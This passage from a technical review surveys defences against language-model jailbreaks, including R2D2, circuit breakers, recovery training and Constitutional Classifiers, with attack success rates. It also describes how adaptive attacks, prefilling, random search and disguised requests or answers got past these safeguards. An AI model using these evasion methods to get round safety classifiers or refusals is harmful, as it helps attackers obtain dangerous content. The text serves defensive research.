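Adversarial training had made text classifiers more resistant to HotFlip, but GCG is far slower, so generating enough examples to train on takes a lot of compute. Jain and colleagues instead trained on harmful prompts written by people. GCG still succeeded on 95% or 96% of requests, about as often as before.

*HarmBench* (2024) introduced a cheaper way to train on GCG itself, called R2D2. It keeps a pool of 180 adversarial prompts throughout training. At each training step, it picks eight of them, improves them with five GCG steps against the current model, and then updates the model. It also restarts a fifth of the pool at regular intervals to keep the prompts varied. The training loss has three parts:

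loss = −log[1 − p(target prefix | prompt)] − log p(refusal | prompt) + loss on ordinary conversations

The first term penalises the model for making GCG's target likely. It is 0.92 when the target has a probability of 0.6, and 0.05 when the probability is 0.05. The second term trains the model to give a fixed refusal, and the third is meant to preserve the model's general abilities.

A full GCG run took 20 minutes per prompt on an A100 chip. Running it from scratch for eight prompts at each of the 500 training steps would have taken about 1,300 chip-hours. With the shared pool, training took 16 hours on eight chips, or 128 chip-hours.

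GCG succeeded on 5.9% of the HarmBench requests against the model trained with R2D2, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B and 30.2% against Llama 2 13B. GCG could not reach a low loss on the R2D2 model. The training gave less protection against attacks that were less like GCG, such as those in which a second language model writes the prompts.

Andriushchenko and colleagues then attacked R2D2 with random search and a prompt structured differently from the one they used on other models. They succeeded on all 50 of their AdvBench requests, as judged by GPT-4. The gap between 5.9% and 100% is partly due to the different requests and judge, but R2D2 shows the same weakness when tested with HarmBench's own requests and judge. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), GCG succeeded on 7.8% of requests to R2D2, while reused prompts written by another language model succeeded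 on 68.7%.

R2D2 had learned to resist GCG's search for prompts that make a model begin its reply with a particular kind of opening. Its GCG score was accurate, but it was little evidence of how well the model would resist other attacks.

The training also reduced the model's conversational ability. R2D2 scored 6.0 out of 10 on MT-Bench, which tests this ability. The comparison model, a version of Mistral 7B, scored 6.5 according to *HarmBench* and 7.6 according to *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, so the loss was either a modest 0.5 points or a substantial 1.6.

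### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is a change to a model's weights that disrupts the model's internal state when the model starts to produce harmful text. It does not depend on recognising the attack, so in principle it can work against new attack prompts.

The training uses one set of harmful replies and another of ordinary conversations and refusals. For harmful text, it pushes the new model's activations away from those of the original model. The loss is the cosine similarity between the two, with negative values counted as zero:

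harmful-text loss = max[0, cos(original activations, new activations)]

If the original activations were (3, 1) and the new ones were also (3, 1), the loss would be 1. If the new ones were (−1, 3), they would be at right angles to the original ones and the loss would be zero. The model can then no longer use the pattern it relied on to continue the harmful text, and it typically refuses or produces incoherent text. A second loss keeps the activations on ordinary conversations close to the original ones.

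The harmful set contains the replies without the users' requests. Including the requests would put a safety-trained model into its refusing state, so the training would never reach the activations it is meant to disrupt.

The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench requests from *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*.

| Attack | Mistral 7B | With circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B | With circuit breakers |
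|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Prompts refined by another model (PAIR) | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Optimised embeddings | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |

The defence helped against many more kinds of attack than R2D2 did, including prefilling, in which the attacker writes the opening of the reply for the model. It also reduced general ability only slightly, with Llama 3's MT-Bench score falling from 8.05 to 8.00.

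Geisler and colleagues then used their judge-based REINFORCE objective to attack the Llama 3 model with circuit breakers. Ordinary GCG, with its affirmative-start objective, succeeded on only 2% of 200 HarmBench requests, while the same search with the new objective succeeded on 23%. The circuit breakers still helped considerably, since the new attack succeeded on 73% of requests to the undefended model, but they were far weaker than they had appeared when tested with ordinary GCG.

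Geisler and colleagues also report a success rate of 50%, which their abstract presents as a rise from 2%. The two figures come from different sets of requests. The 50% applies only to requests on which the judge-based attack had already succeeded against the undefended model, about 146 of the 200. Half of those is 73, or about 37% of the full set. The defended model also tended to stutter late in its replies, so some of the successes may have been of little use.

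A GCG success rate of 2% can mean that no working suffix exists or that the search is optimising for the wrong target. Running ordinary GCG again cannot show which is true. A tester has to use an adaptive attack, which changes the objective, the form of the prompt or the search to suit the defence. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues got past all 12 published defences they tested with adaptive attacks.

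### Training a model to recover from a bad opening

If safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply, developers could also train the model to refuse later in the reply. Qi and colleagues did this with 256 examples in which a reply starts with part of a harmful answer and then turns into a refusal. The harmful part was between 1 and 100 tokens long in half of the training cases and was left out in the rest, so that the refusal came at the start as usual. They also trained the model to keep its original replies to harmless instructions.

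| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Prefilling with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Repeated sampling with varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The training did little damage to the model's replies to ordinary instructions, which beat those of a reference model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. The training helped most against prefilling, the attack it most resembled. GCG still worked on about one request in five, even without being adapted to the new training. Anyone who could fine-tune the model on harmful examples could still undo much of the protection.

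The two follow-ups below disagree about how far this approach can go. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested a Gemma 2 9B model given the same kind of training, prefilling its responses with up to thousands of tokens of harmful text. After 500 tokens, the model refused between 47% and 61% of requests, depending on the dataset, while the version without this training refused almost none. The training therefore helped the model keep refusing after longer prefills, but its refusals still broke down when the prefill was long enough.

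Fine-tuning on harmless instructions for 50 steps also removed most of the protection, cutting the refusal rate at 100 tokens from 90% to 10%. The training did not help against AutoDAN, the genetic attack, which succeeded 94% of the time on the trained model and 92% on the original.

In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that changing the training order could deepen refusals without special recovery examples. They started with three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters whose refusals had been removed, and trained them on pairs of safe and unsafe replies. Their method begins with pairs where the model's own reply is closer to the safe one, and moves to harder pairs in three stages.

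Across five attacks, the average success rate was 20.9%, compared with 37.4% for the same training in random order. GCG's success rate fell from 23.6% to 10.4% on Llama 3 8B and from 31.6% to 13.4% on Qwen3 8B. The success rate of prefilling fell from 41.6% to 29.1% on Llama 3 8B and from 60.0% to 23.5% on Qwen3 8B. Scores on two tests of general ability changed by at most about 3 points, and the models hardly ever refused harmless requests.

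Kumar and colleagues also measured how much the training suppressed each token of an unsafe reply:

suppression = log p(token) before training − log p(token) after training

Between positions 20 and 100, the average suppression was 9.0 with the new order and 3.3 with the random one. A suppression of 9.0 makes a token about 8,000 times less likely, and 3.3 makes it about 27 times less likely. This is good evidence that the training affected tokens well beyond the opening words. The GCG figures are weaker evidence, because Kumar and colleagues optimised the suffixes on the standard release of each model and then tried them on the newly trained one. A search run directly on the trained model would probably do better.

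### Intervening while the model runs

The paper that introduced the attention-hijacking account also proposes a defence based on it. The defence finds the strongest 1% of the attention contributions from the user's message to the last template tokens and reduces each to a tenth of its size. It doesn't require training or identifying which part of the message is the suffix.

On 1,500 GCG prompts with an original success rate of 60%, this defence lowered the rate to 9% on Gemma 2, 16% on Qwen2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1. Scores on two tests of general ability fell by no more than about 2 points. However, the prompts came from searches on the undefended models, and an attacker who knew about the defence could look for a suffix that spreads its influence over many weaker contributions. The evaluation also included no other kinds of jailbreak.

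Zhang and colleagues proposed checking the reply while the model generates it. At intervals, their defence inserts the tokens that mark the start of the model's turn, which can make the model start refusing again. It then applies a simple classifier to the model's internal state at these tokens to decide whether to stop the reply.

With 500 harmful tokens prefilled on Gemma 2 9B, the classifier stopped at least 99.7% of replies on all four datasets. It wrongly stopped at most 1.8% of replies on each of eight harmless benchmarks. It still worked after 1,000 steps of harmless fine-tuning, although such fine-tuning had quickly undone the recovery training. Each check took about 25 milliseconds, compared with nearly 500 for a separate safety model reading a 10,000-token reply.

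The main tests used standard versions of GCG, AutoDAN and two attacks that use a second language model. None of these attacks was designed to fool the classifier as well as the model, so the results have the same limitation as the early results for R2D2 and circuit breakers. A few harmful tokens can also reach the user before the check stops the reply.

### Limiting what the interface reveals

A provider can also withhold the log-probabilities that random search uses. The search tries to raise the log-probability of an opening word such as "Sure", and a service that reports log-probabilities gives the exact value in one query. Without them, the attacker has to estimate it by collecting replies. If a model begins 2% of its replies with "Sure", the attacker needs about 800 replies to estimate that share with a standard error of half a percentage point, and would have to repeat this for every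 candidate suffix.

Hiding log-probabilities does not stop an attacker from trying suffixes found on another model, or from using a judge to score the replies. It also helps little if another route of attack stays open. In 2024, Anthropic's service reported no log-probabilities but allowed prefilling. Andriushchenko and colleagues combined prefilling with a hand-written prompt, without any search, and reported success on all 50 requests for five Claude models, although many of the successes on Claude 2.1 were false positives.

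Restricting log-probabilities and prefilling affects legitimate users. Developers use log-probabilities to see how confident a model is, rank possible answers and flag doubtful ones for a person to check. Safety researchers use them to measure how close a model is to giving a harmful reply. Prefilling lets developers fix the format of a reply or skip an introduction.

OpenAI kept reporting log-probabilities in 2024 but restricted them, while Anthropic ended prefilling with Claude 4.6. Li and colleagues found that prefilling attacks still worked on several other commercial models at the end of 2025. Circuit-breaker training may be an alternative for providers that want to keep prefilling. It made prefilling attacks much less effective on Llama 3, though the test did not adapt the attack to the defence.

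### Separate classifiers

Many deployed services use separate models to check the main model's inputs and outputs. An output classifier has an advantage against optimised suffixes because, although the suffix may be unreadable, the harmful answer has to be readable to be useful. The classifier can judge that answer without knowing how the attacker obtained it.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe such a system from Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, had a language model generate examples of each, and trained one classifier to check prompts and another to check replies. After every token, the output classifier estimates how likely the full reply is to be harmful, and it stops the reply if the estimate passes a threshold. They say that the output classifier mitigates GCG and that the input classifier blocks attempts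 to get around the output classifier.

The system is designed to block universal jailbreaks, which Anthropic defines as strategies that get detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in a field, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered rewards of up to $15,000. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got the prototype to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives.

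The prototype classifiers refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A later version blocked over 95% of a set of new jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It refused an extra 0.38% of real user traffic and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers found two general ways past the older design in Anthropic's continued testing. Some spread a harmful request over a longer, harmless-looking text, and some had the model disguise its answer so that the output made sense only alongside the prompt. Anthropic therefore replaced the older design's two classifiers with one that reads the reply together with the prompt.

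An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the protected model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gave.

| System | Queries by attackers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
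| Two stages, cheap then expensive | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |

These counts are small. At the older system's rate, 226,000 queries would have led to about four vulnerabilities, so finding two could be luck. The evidence of improvement is somewhat better for the two-stage system, which had five vulnerabilities, compared with about eleven expected at the older rate.

The two-stage system sends every exchange through a small classifier and passes about 10% of them to a larger one. The small classifier can be oversensitive because flagging an exchange only triggers a closer look. Anthropic then replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to activations the main model has already computed, and used a second probe alongside the large classifier.

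The final version used about a fortieth of the compute of the single classifier. In a trial on live traffic, it flagged 500 in every million exchanges, compared with the 2025 system's 3,800 extra refusals per million. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody got answers to all eight questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model's.

Cunningham and colleagues do not describe the system as unbreakable. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the earlier two-stage version, with substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic also ran the tests on its own system, and the evaluation covers only weapons questions, so it doesn't show how a service would handle the mix of requests in AdvBench or HarmBench.

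### When a model fails and when a service fails

An attack in a laboratory usually targets a model with no other defences around it. The researcher may have the weights, can run as many searches as the budget allows, and risks nothing by failing. An attack on a protected service has to get the prompt past an input check, make the model comply, and get the answer past an output check. If an attack had a 50% chance of success against the model and a 5% chance of getting past an independent classifier, it would succeed 2.5% of the time.

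In practice, layers of defence don't fail independently, because the same disguise may get past both the model and the classifier, and an adaptive attacker will look for one that does. But evading every layer can make the model's answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues applied two jailbreaks of this kind to Claude Opus 4 while it answered difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. An attacker who gets through may therefore receive an unreliable answer, though the gap between the two results suggests that better attacks could preserve more of the model's ability.

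A service can also keep parts of its defence secret and watch for suspicious behaviour. Jain and colleagues point out that much of the security of Apple's Face ID and YouTube's Content ID comes from hidden model parameters. They argue that a defence has value if it greatly increases the resources an attacker needs, even if someone with full access could break it. Security researchers, however, usually assume that the attacker knows the design, because secrets leak and persistent attackers learn from their failures.

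Services can fail in ways that a test of the model would miss. While outsiders were attacking Anthropic's prototype, one report at first appeared to describe a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had correctly flagged the reply.

None of these outer layers protects an open model once someone else is running it. The user can switch off a filter, ignore a classifier and prefill any reply. Defences built into the weights, such as circuit breakers or recovery training, are harder to remove, but the user can still remove them by fine-tuning the model.
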